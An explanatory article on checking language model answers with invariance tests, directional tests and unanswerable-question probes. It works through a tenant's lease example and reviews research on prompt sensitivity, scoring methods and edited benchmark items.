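# Sensitivity tests and unanswerable questions as checks on language model answers

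## What the two kinds of test are

Sensitivity tests and unanswerable-question probes are two ways to check what a language model's answer depends on without looking inside the model. In a sensitivity test, a tester makes a controlled change to the prompt and compares the answers before and after. In an unanswerable-question probe, the tester asks a question that cannot be answered from the supplied material and checks whether the response indicates this. Sensitivity tests derive from software engineering and the probes from research on machine reading comprehension, and both are older than the chatbots people now test with them.

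These tests are needed because a correct-looking answer can have several origins. Suppose someone gives a model a contract, asks for the notice period and gets the reply "60 days". The model may have taken the number from the contract, repeated what was usual in the contracts it was trained on, or produced a plausible number with no particular basis. The reply alone does not show which. Asking the model where it found the number doesn't settle the matter, because the origin of that answer is just as uncertain.

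A *language model* is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating. The *prompt* is everything the model receives before it starts writing, including the user's question, any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and any attached document. If the instructions tell the model to answer from a particular document, that document is the *source*. Most services pick each piece partly at random, favoring more probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A tester who changes the prompt and gets a different answer therefore has to check whether it would have changed anyway. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer.

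### Four tests on one lease

Suppose a tenant has a two-page lease that sets a monthly rent of $1,400, a start date of 1 March and a notice period of 60 days. It contains nothing about a deposit, and the word "garage" does not appear. The tenant puts the lease into the prompt, asks "How much notice must I give before moving out?" and gets "60 days".

The tenant could first reword the question as "If I want to leave, how far ahead do I have to tell the landlord?" The lease and the meaning of the question haven't changed, so the answer should still be 60 days. This is an *invariance test*, a sensitivity test in which the change preserves the meaning and so should not alter the answer. If the model repeatedly answers "one month" to the new wording and "60 days" to the old, the wording is affecting the answer. Consistent answers of "60 days" don't prove that the model used the lease, though,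 because a model that ignored it and told everybody 60 days would also pass.

To catch that model, the tenant changes 60 to 30 in the lease, leaves every other word alone, and asks the original question again. The correct answer is now 30 days. This is a *directional test*, in which the change alters the correct answer and the model's answer should change with it in a known way. A model that still replies "60 days" has failed to use the number in the lease.

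Next the tenant restores the lease and asks, "How much is the deposit?" The right response is an *abstention*, which declines to give a definite answer and says that information is missing or that the question is faulty. An example is "The lease does not mention a deposit." "$1,400" would be a *false answer*, a definite answer where abstention was right. It is an easy mistake to make because landlords often ask for a month's rent as a deposit, and the lease states the rent. People ask such questions about real documents. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts reviewed 573 questions that companies' privacy policies had left unanswered. Among the relevant and clearly phrased ones, 95.7% sought something that a reader could reasonably expect a privacy policy to contain.

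The last question is "Who maintains the garage?" The question itself is partly at fault, because it assumes a garage that the lease never mentions. A model that replies "the landlord" has accepted that assumption. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) has a category for unanswerable questions with a false premise. The deposit and garage questions are both *unanswerable-question probes*, which the tester chose because the source, or the question as posed, does not determine an answer.

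Catching the simplest ways of cheating takes a mixture of these tests. The model that always replies "60 days" passes the invariance test and fails the other three. A model that always replies "the lease does not say" is useless, but it passes the invariance test and both probes. Its fault shows only on questions that have an answer, where it declines to answer something it could have answered (*false abstention*).

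### Where the tests came from

Comparing a program's outputs with one another was already a way to test ordinary software in the 1990s. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses the problem that testers often have no independent way of knowing the right output. For example, nobody can easily confirm that a program has found the shortest route between two points in a large road network. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The tester can run the program again with the ends swapped, and if the two distances differ, at least one is wrong, even though the true distance is still unknown.

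Another of their examples is closer to the problem with language models. A search program with one faulty line looked for the number 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, and correctly reported that it was sixth. The fault made the program skip an entry whenever it moved to the upper part of the list. Searches for the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40, showed that the program had reached the right answer by a wrong procedure.

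Software testers call the required link between outputs a metamorphic relation. A program that breaks one probably has a fault, but *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) cautions that a program that breaks none of them may still contain faults. Whether the tests find a fault depends largely on which relations the tester tries.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to language processing in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a method and software tool called CheckList. CheckList tests a model without examining its internals, using three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks one skill with a batch of simple cases that have known answers. An invariance test applies a change that should leave the output the same. A directional expectation test applies a change that should shift the output in a particular direction. Only the minimum functionality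 test needs an answer key. The other two can use unlabelled text because they compare two outputs of the same model.

Their term "directional" is a little broader than the lease example suggests. In some of their tests the expected result was a specific new label, but in others it was only a limit on how the output could change. When they added "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, they required only that the model's rating of the tweet's mood not become more positive. When they added negative phrases to tweets, the rating from Google's commercial model became more positive by more than a small tolerance in 34.6% of cases. Swapping one place name for another, which should not affect a tweet's mood, changed the model's output in 20.8% of cases.

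They also tested a model that answered questions about a passage, which is closer to the tenant's situation. It scored 93.2 out of 100 on SQuAD, a standard reading test at the time, but swapping two adjacent letters in the question changed its answer in 11.6% of cases. When asked for the ideal "duty" of a Newcomen steam engine, it answered 7 million, but when "duty" was misspelled as "udty", it answered 5 million, another figure in the passage. These were small, specialised models from 2019 and 2020, so their failure rates are no guide to current systems. The method has lasted, as has the finding that a model could do very well on a benchmark and still fail because of a typing error.

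In the same year Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), concentrated on edits that change the right answer. They worried that when the same people write the training and test questions in the same way, both sets carry the same accidental patterns, which a model can exploit without the skill the test is meant to measure. They therefore had experts make small edits by hand to existing test items. One item, for example, paired the claim that uniforms should be worn at school with the remark that uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to eliminate. The remark counts against that claim, but supports it once "worn" is changed to "banned".

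A *contrast set* is the small group of edited items around one original. Formally, it is a sample of inputs x′ within a short distance ε of the original input x, typically chosen so that the correct answer to x′ differs from that to x. In practice, Gardner and his co-authors had no formula for distance in language and relied on the experts' judgement of what counted as a small change. They then scored models by *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which the model answers every item correctly, including the original. For example, a lease set might contain versions with 60, 30 and 90 days. A model that gets two of the three right has 67% accuracy on that set, but the set counts as a failure for consistency. The measure is strict by design. A model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three items right in only about 51% of such sets (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

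On DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting and arithmetic over a paragraph, the model Gardner and colleagues tested scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, and it got every item right in only 39.0% of the sets. On the dataset with the school uniforms, the score fell only from 90.3 to 85.7, with every item right in 78.8% of the sets. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers took the tests themselves on four of the ten datasets, and their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points. They also acknowledged that a contrast set can show that a model makes mistakes near a given example but cannot confirm that it makes none, because nobody can write out every possible edit.

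Unanswerable questions in reading tests have a different origin. In the first version of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, every question had its answer in the accompanying paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang pointed out in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) that a system could therefore score well by picking whichever phrase seemed most related to the question, without checking that the paragraph supported it as an answer. Some systems had already passed human accuracy on exact match, the strictest measure.

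Paid crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions for SQuAD 2.0 that the paragraphs could not answer. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentioned a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, and also mentioned the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question was "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the tempting wrong answer was the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Similarly, if a tenant asks about the deposit and the lease gives only the $1,400 rent, the rent is the tempting wrong answer.

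The best system tested had an F1 score of 66.3 on the new test, compared with 89.5 for people. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, but on unanswerable questions abstaining earns full marks and any other response earns zero. The same design had scored 85.8 on the old version. About half of the new test's questions had no answer, so a system that abstained on every question would have scored 48.9. The best system was closer to that score than to human performance. When systems did answer an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the planted wrong answer about half the time, as did people who made the same mistake.

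### A model, a setup or a single answer

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) separates trusting a model enough to put it into service from trusting one prediction enough to act on it. One of its examples is a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was right on 94% of posts held back from training, but it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. Someone who looked only at the 94% would have had good reason to trust the program, but would have been wrong to trust it on posts from elsewhere.

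With language models, a test can also assess the model with a given prompt and source, which falls between testing the model in general and testing a single answer. The same model may abstain on the deposit question when its instructions confine it to the lease, and give a figure when they do not. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of governments for outside testers, counts prompt format and settings as part of the evaluation procedure. It warns that a prompt ill-suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. The tenant instead wants to know how the model behaves with the prompt the tenant used.

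*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes trusting a system as trusting it to keep to a particular "contract" in a particular context, and the person has to say what that contract is. For the lease, it might be that the model answers from the document and indicates when the document has no answer. The paper adds that trust based on a system's behaviour is trust in the evaluation, so it is only as good as the match between the test cases and the cases that will matter later.

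The only answer that matters to a tenant about to send a letter to the landlord is the original "60 days". Each of the four tests gives the same model a different question or a different lease, rather than rerunning the original. How useful a test is to the tenant therefore depends on how closely the model's behaviour in the test runs resembles its behaviour in the first run.

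## Changing the wording and keeping the meaning

In the lease example, the tenant reworded one question once and compared two answers, which is too little for a test. If the answers differ, the cause may be chance rather than the wording. If they match, a third wording might still have produced a different answer. In a proper invariance test, the tester uses several wordings, runs each several times, and decides in advance which answers count as the same.

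### Writing the variants and checking their meaning

Testers mostly reword the question, change its formatting, reorder the options of a multiple-choice question, or add typing errors. Some also swap the names in a maths problem, as the GSM-Symbolic test does. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied a wide range of such edits to eight benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. They used a language model to write paraphrases. They also put five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of a prompt, deleted small words, split and merged words, and added typos. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites work by Alzahrani and colleagues in which minor reorderings of the options moved models by up to eight places in the rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering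 many subjects. Reordering is only fair if no option refers to another, as "both A and B" does.

Each variant needs a check, because an invariance test is valid only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Romanou and colleagues counted an edit as safe if it kept the correct answer the same and removed no information needed to reach it. For the four riskiest edits, a model judge (a language model that grades or classifies text) found five failures in 2,400 cases. The failures involved words that the answer depended on. For example, splitting "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a relation between quantities ambiguous.

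Tran (2026) presented *perturber*, a software tool for making such edits, and asked a model judge whether the original and edited texts meant the same thing. Formatting edits passed every time, but word-level edits such as typos and dropped words passed only 74% of the time. Even when a garbled sentence no longer means quite the same thing, it may still leave only one option that could be right. Tran also measured how many characters each edit changed, since a judge will naturally approve an edit that changes almost nothing.

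Automatic synonyms need particular care because they can change the meaning. In Alkaeed (2026), *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, a program replaced medical terms with close matches. "Fever" became "pyrexia", which means the same thing, but "auscultation" (listening to the body) became "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. A model that changes its answer after the second edit hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

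Differences of emphasis are harder to judge. *When Stability Fails* (2026) compared two prompts for choosing genes from the same table of results, one stressing statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. Models could give nearly the same list every time they received one prompt and still give a different list for the other, as a human analyst might reasonably do.

### Fifty answers to one question

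Suppose the tenant writes ten wordings of the notice question and runs each five times. Before counting the answers, the tenant has to decide which ones mean the same thing. "60 days" and "sixty days' notice" clearly do. "Two months" can be 59, 61 or 62 days, so under a lease it may be a different answer. A program that compares words would get some of these wrong. For example, one common scoring rule gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the answer key has "50 years".

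The tenant marks each answer 1 if it amounts to 60 days and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows made-up results for two models that each get 40 of 50 answers right.

| | Wordings 1–7 | Wording 8 | Wording 9 | Wording 10 | Variance between wordings | Variance between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 5 each | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| Model B | 4 of 5 each | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.160 |

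The last two columns come from splitting the total variance. If pᵢ is the share of correct answers for wording i, and p is the share over all 50 answers, then

p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term on the right is the variation between wordings, and the second is the variation between repeats of the same wording. For both models the total is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For Model A, 80% of the total comes from the wording, and the tenant can reduce that part by avoiding wordings 9 and 10. For Model B, none of it comes from the wording, and the model is wrong one time in five however the tenant asks.

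With only five runs, some of the difference between wordings is due to chance. For model A, chance would account for about 0.007 of the 0.128, so most of the difference remains after correcting for it. The correction could matter considerably if the wording effect were smaller.

Suppose the tenant had run each wording only once. If model B is right 80% of the time on every wording, independently, the chance that all ten answers agree is only about 11%. In the other 89% of cases, at least one wording would seem to have changed the model's answer, even though wording has no effect on this model. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises most studies of prompting for this design, which treats a single output as representative of everything the model might have written.

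Many testers try to avoid the problem by setting the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero. The model then picks the most probable piece of text at every step. Messing points out that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, because a piece with a 51% probability gets picked every time, just like one with 99%. It doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. He cites Yuan and colleagues, who found standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero, caused by the computing infrastructure.

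The effects of changing the wording can exceed chance variation. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested five supposedly equivalent wordings of an instruction for labelling data. The variance between wordings was about 32 times what the variation within each wording would predict (F(4, 95) = 32.32). Restructuring the clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other wordings. Using synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which was within the range of chance.

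### Measures for many questions

For a whole benchmark, testers usually put every question into the same *prompt template*, a fixed frame of instructions and formatting, and then repeat the benchmark with other templates. The *range* is the best accuracy minus the worst. It is easy to understand, but it tends to grow as a tester tries more templates, so ranges from 5 templates and from 100 aren't comparable. The *standard deviation* uses all the scores. With accuracies A₁ to Aₙ and mean Ā, it is

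s = √[ (1/n) Σ(Aᵢ − Ā)² ].

Accuracies of 80, 82, 84 and 90% have a range of 10 points and a standard deviation of about 3.7 points.

People who use a benchmark to choose between models care more about whether the order of the models changes. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. For K models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [K(K² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a model's rank under one template and its rank under another. Identical rankings give 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. If four models keep their places except that the top two swap, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. With only four models, then, one swap costs a lot.

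Neither measure looks at individual questions. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two that do, for tasks where the model sorts texts into C categories. They first average the model's probabilities over Q wordings of the instruction:

p(y|x) = (1/Q) Σ p(y|x, wordingᵢ).

*Sensitivity* is the entropy of this average, a measure of how spread out it is, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

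S(x) = −Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) / ln C.

Say a model has to label lease clauses as the tenant's duty or the landlord's. If ten wordings all give the same label for a clause, sensitivity is 0. If they split five and five it is 1, and a split of eight to two gives 0.72. The tester needs no answer key, only the labels. *Consistency* does need one, because it compares two texts, x and x′, that belong in the same category:

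consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(y|x) − p(y|x′)|.

If the answers for one tenant's-duty clause split eight to two and those for another split five to five, their consistency is 0.7. Errica and colleagues use sensitivity and consistency together to diagnose the cause of errors. When sensitivity is high, high consistency suggests that the rewordings cause the same mistakes throughout a category, so a better prompt may help, while low consistency suggests a problem with the model.

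Because the sensitivity score averages the probabilities, it mixes variation between repeats of the same wording with variation between wordings. A model that answers eight to two at random on every wording gets 0.72, the same as model B. Errica and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the temperature to zero in their experiments, which used 30 wordings. A low score also does not mean that the answers are right. On a task of sorting scientific papers into seven fields, Llama 3 had a sensitivity of only 0.043 with the simplest prompt, but its F1 score, which is close to plain accuracy on a task like this, was 0.63. Agreement between answers may still be some sign that they are correct.

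### The dispute over scoring

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) summarises several early studies that reported very large effects. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capitals and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues collected over 6.5 million instances from 20 models on 39 tasks, and found that paraphrases changed both the scores and the ranking of models. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% on its worst prompt, 45 points below its best. All three studies date from 2024 or earlier.

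In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. They tested seven models, four small open ones and three from OpenAI and Google, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Three of the benchmarks were multiple choice: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond. The other three asked for free-form answers about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics (MATH) and facts (SimpleQA).

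For the multiple-choice questions, the older method they examined was *log-likelihood scoring*. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. This can go wrong when the template changes. One of the 12 templates asked for a reply in the form "I have chosen option", followed by the choice. A model that follows this instruction should put most of its probability on "I" as the next word, so the probabilities of the option letters at that point may reveal little about which option it would have chosen.

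Hua and colleagues then let the models write full responses and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each one matched the answer key. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Under the old scoring, its accuracy had ranged from 0.25, the level expected from guessing among four options, to 0.90. The lowest scores were probably due to a flaw in the procedure rather than gaps in Gemma-2's knowledge of science.

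The rankings also became steadier, though the headline figures overstate the improvement. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.15 with the old scoring to 0.50 with the judge on GPQA, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, and from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge. The headline rise on GPQA, from 0.15 to 0.90, compares those four models under the old scoring with all seven models under the judge.

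Hua and colleagues checked in two ways whether the judge was overlooking real differences. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge. Three students also graded 3,600 responses by hand, and their majority verdicts mostly matched the first judge's, least closely on NarrativeQA. The scorer needs to accept a right answer in any form, but it doesn't have to be a language model. For MATH, a rule-based scorer that could recognise equivalent expressions also gave steady rankings (0.96, the same as the first judge to two decimal places).

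A model judge is a safer remedy when it has an answer key than when it doesn't. Messing had three judges rate whether responses to 36 prompts were safe, which requires judgement rather than matching an answer key. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. A team that switched to a model judge for this kind of task to remove one source of noise could introduce a larger one.

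### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues concluded that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct, but their own human ratings make that hard to accept for single answers. The students graded 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and only 73% of the questions had the same verdict, right or wrong, every time. The figure was 88% on SimpleQA, 86% on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA. Gemma-2 was therefore right with some templates and wrong with others on 24 of the 50 GPQA questions. These figures undercount how often the answers changed, because two different wrong answers both count as "wrong".

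Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because the changes can cancel out. Suppose Gemma-2 always got 10 of the 50 questions right and 16 wrong, and got each of the other 24 right under five of the 12 templates. If those correct answers were spread evenly, ten of the 24 would be right under each template, and the model would score 20 out of 50 every time. Its accuracy would have a standard deviation of zero, even though nearly half of its answers depended on the template.

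The 73% may overstate the effect of wording. Hua and colleagues ran each template only once at temperature zero, so they can't tell which changes came from the template and which from leftover noise that might also appear between two runs of the same template. Changes caused by noise would hardly make the individual answers more reliable, though.

Tran's examples also come from ARC-Challenge. Replacing words with others that people commonly confuse changed about fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost the same. Other correct answers became wrong after a doubled space or a typo. Tran used a form of log-likelihood scoring, which is open to the objection from Hua and colleagues, but edited only the question and kept the answer options identical, so the scoring problem that comes from changing the answer format doesn't explain these changes.

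Sadrieh measured how much of the variation depended on the particular pairing of a template with an example. Across four models, this pairing accounted for 54% of the variability per example on average, and over 70% on some tasks. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. This makes it hard to choose one wording for all questions, since a wording that improves the answer to one question may worsen the answer to another.

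The distinction between averages and answers also explains why two results on MMLU seem to conflict. Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% over four wordings, and all the wording terms together contributed 2.7% of the variance. Romanou and colleagues attributed over half of the variance to their edits. Messing studied the uncertainty in a benchmark's average score, most of which comes from the choice of questions, while Romanou and colleagues studied how often the answer to the same question changed from right to wrong or back. Their edits were also much rougher than Messing's rewordings, and they acknowledge that their figure is an upper limit because they ran each variant only once.

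### Accidental edits and medical questions

*Brittlebench* tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Both date from 2025 and have successors by now, but they are far newer than the models in the early studies. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.6% on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It lost 6.5 points to runs of extra spaces, 4.3 to typos, and at most 0.4 to paraphrasing. GPT-5, set to do minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points to typos and up to 5.7 to paraphrasing. Among the six open models, a single type of edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

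Some of these errors are unrealistic, because the typo program by default gave each word an even chance of an error, which is worse than most people's typing. The scoring may also have lowered some results, because Romanou and colleagues extracted the answer from a marked field in the response and would have missed a right answer outside it. The clearest example of this kind of problem was a programming test, where one Qwen model's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9% after word-level edits. The models had copied the stray spaces into their code, so it no longer ran even where the logic was sound.

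Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning reduced the average loss from three of the most damaging edits only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Alkaeed's medical example includes both a scoring failure and a real change of answer. The prompt described a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and asked for the most likely diagnosis in two fields named "answer" and "explanation". With the original prompt, the model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After a change of vocabulary, it gave the same diagnosis but renamed the fields, which a strict program would mark wrong even though a doctor would see no difference. After a change of sentence structure, it chose pulmonary oedema, a different condition with different treatment, and even a better scorer would have to mark that wrong. The models in the study, including GPT-3.5 and Llama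 3, are old, and one output per wording doesn't show how often the original prompt would also have led to the wrong diagnosis. The example is therefore better evidence that the content of each changed answer needs checking than it is for any failure rate in current medical systems.

### What might cause it inside the model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called hidden states, and transforms them through a series of layers. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) found that the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning start close together in language models and move further apart from layer to layer. In an image classifier they trained, the hidden states of pictures of the same kind of object instead moved closer together through most of the layers.

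They connect this to the output with a first-order approximation. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states for two prompts, and g measures how steeply the log probability of the correct next piece of text changes around h₀, then

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖, approximately.

The upper limit on how much the answers can differ rises with the distance between the hidden states, but a large distance doesn't guarantee different answers. Liu and Chu therefore also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. That supports their account, although making two internal states identical would probably make the outputs more alike whatever the original cause. The language models they tested had at most 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result may not carry over to large commercial systems.

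Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied how combinations of words contribute to an answer. When a model was asked which of four animals does not lay eggs, the combination of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" pushed it strongly towards the right option. Changing the heading "Answers" to "ANSWERS" removed that push, and the model picked a wrong option. In other examples the answer stayed the same, so an invariance test would record a pass, but the effects of 60–80% of the important combinations changed substantially. Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found less of this instability in larger models, in models further trained on instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples. By contrast, Cao and colleagues, who looked at scores, had found slightly more variation in the 70-billion-parameter Llama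 2 than in the 7-billion one.

Sadrieh's explanation begins with training. Each training example produces a small correction to every parameter. When Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of the same instruction, 57% of the parameters received corrections in opposite directions from at least two phrasings, and averaging the corrections cancelled about a fifth of their total size. When Sadrieh retrained all of a model's parameters, methods that resolved these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation per example, with little loss of accuracy.

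## Changing a fact that should change the answer

Training methods like Sadrieh's can make a model's answers steadier, but the model that ignores the lease and always replies "60 days" is already perfectly steady. The tenant also needs to try edits that should change the answer, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The answer changed | The answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| **It should change** | Correct, if the new answer is the right one | Missed change |
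| **It should stay the same** | Unwarranted change | Correct |

Whether an edit should change the answer depends on the question. Changing the tenant's age from 30 to 70 should not affect an answer about the notice period, but it should affect one about a pensioner discount. The evaluation in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore has a separate measure for prompts in which a demographic detail bears on the answer.

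A score should require both right behaviours. Let s be the share of meaning-preserving edits after which the answer stays the same, and c the share of fact-changing edits after which the model gives the new correct answer. A plain average of the two is too generous, because the model that ignores the lease has s = 1 and c = 0 and would get 50%. The harmonic mean,

H = 2sc / (s + c),

is zero if either share is zero. Suppose the tenant makes 50 edits of each kind. A second model keeps its answer after 45 of the meaning-preserving edits and gives the new correct answer after 30 of the others. Its average is 75% and its H is 0.72. Researchers who alter facts stored inside a model have a similar problem, since the altered fact should change and related facts should not. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) also uses a harmonic mean to combine the success rates.

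H does not measure whether the model handled both kinds of edit on the same lease. If the tenant made one edit of each kind to 50 leases, the second model got both right on between 25 and 30 of them. Counting only those leases gives a stricter score, similar to the one used for contrast sets.

### Building a directional test

The tenant first picks a fact that the answer depends on, then changes that fact and nothing else. If the lease gives the notice period as "60 days" on one page and "two months" on the other, changing only the first makes the lease inconsistent. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote rules to prevent such inconsistencies when they replaced the names and numbers in 100 Wikipedia passages. If a passage gave fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers still had to add up. The work took about two hours per passage, and people had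 to correct almost half of the questions and answers that a model had drafted.

It also helps if the new value is hard to guess. A model might guess a notice period of 30 days because it is common, but it is much less likely to guess 47. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes making two copies of a passage, giving one fact a different invented value in each, and asking the same question about both.

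Next, before running the model, the tenant works out the new correct answer. With 60 days' notice given on 1 June, the tenant can leave on 31 July, and with 30 days' notice, on 1 July. But if the question is "Can I be out by the end of August?", the answer is yes either way, so the edit can't show whether the model used the notice period. Mistakes like this are common when models write the edits. *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) asked six models to make a minimal change to a clinical case that would change the right answer. Only 228 of the 900 edits (25.3%) were valid. Of the 672 failures, 385 didn't change the right answer, and 175 changed far more of the case than necessary.

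With computer programs, the tester can find the new answer by running the changed code. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a changed program only if it runs without error and its output differs from the original's. If several versions qualify, the filter picks the one that executes the most similar set of lines to the original, to keep the problem about as hard.

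Finally, the tenant checks that the answer is the new correct one, not just that it changed. If the lease now says 47 days and the model replies "90 days", the answer has changed but is still wrong. It helps to record whether each answer gives the new value, the old value or something else, because repeating the old value is a different fault from giving some other wrong value.

After a fact is changed, a model can give the expected answer for the wrong reason, especially when only two answers are possible. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tests whether the decisions of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, move in a direction fixed in advance. A change of presentation that added no relevant information reversed 48–80% of a small set of selected, mostly borderline decisions. A tester who had changed a fact in those cases might have credited it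 with reversals that almost any edit would have caused. Testing the same items with an edit that preserves their meaning gives a baseline reversal rate for comparison.

Replacing a name complicates the test further, because names differ in fame as well as in the facts attached to them. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers was longer. The models' choices often contradicted the lengths they gave when asked about each river separately. They tended to choose the more famous name, and the order of the two names had an even larger effect on their choices.

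### Fifty programming problems

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, compared edits that a model should mostly ignore with edits that it should act on. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of short practice exercises for programmers, and asked models to solve edited versions in Python. LeetCode supplies tests for each problem, which list inputs and the outputs a correct program should produce.

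They made three kinds of edit, each in up to ten cumulative steps. The first deleted part of the problem's text at every step. The second replaced a common word with an obscure technical one, so that "characters" became "graphemes" or "phonemes". The third changed a word that the task depended on, for example from "max" to "min". Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the second and third kinds. Each edited problem came in two forms, one with the original function name and one with the neutral name "solved". A descriptive name such as "count_segments" can give away the whole task.

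Ismailov and Asanova tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on every version. To save money, they tested three reasoning models (o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro) only on the second and third kinds of edit with the name hidden. They ran the resulting 11,853 programs against the original tests. They took a pass to mean the model had gone back to the familiar solution, and a failure to mean it had adapted.

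| Edit | Passed original tests, name kept | Passed original tests, name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting text | 85% | 65% |
| Obscure words | 56% | 46% |
| Changing a key word | 46% | 34% |

Deletion made little difference when the name was kept. The models had passed only about 85–92% of the problems before any edit, so 85% is close to their original pass rate. Ismailov and Asanova say this result came after 90% of the prompt was deleted. However, the method they describe deletes 10% of the remaining text at each step, and ten such steps would leave about 35% of the prompt (0.9¹⁰).

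The key-word edits are the directional test, and only 54% of the programs reacted to them. Ismailov and Asanova attribute this result to a single changed word, but the figure covers prompts with one to ten successive changes. By the tenth change, most of the non-reasoning models passed the original tests less than 30% of the time.

Hiding the function name lowered the pass rate for all three kinds of edit. Ismailov and Asanova conclude that the name anchors the model to a familiar solution regardless of the rest of the prompt. Their table gives a gap of 12 points for key-word changes, while their step-by-step analysis gives 3 to 6. Part of the effect has a simpler explanation. Once most of the description has been removed, the name may be the only thing left that identifies the problem, so a model without it fails because it cannot tell what to write. In the key-word edits, a function name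 containing "max" contradicts a description changed to require the minimum, so a model that follows the name has not necessarily overlooked the edit.

### Tests for the edited problem

The study's largest weakness is that it counts any program that fails the original tests as having adapted to the edited problem. A program that crashes or has an ordinary bug also fails those tests. Programs failed on between 8% and 15% of the problems before anyone had edited them, so roughly 39 to 46 of the 54 points can be due to the edits, and some of the programs counted in those points may have been wrong for the edited problem too.

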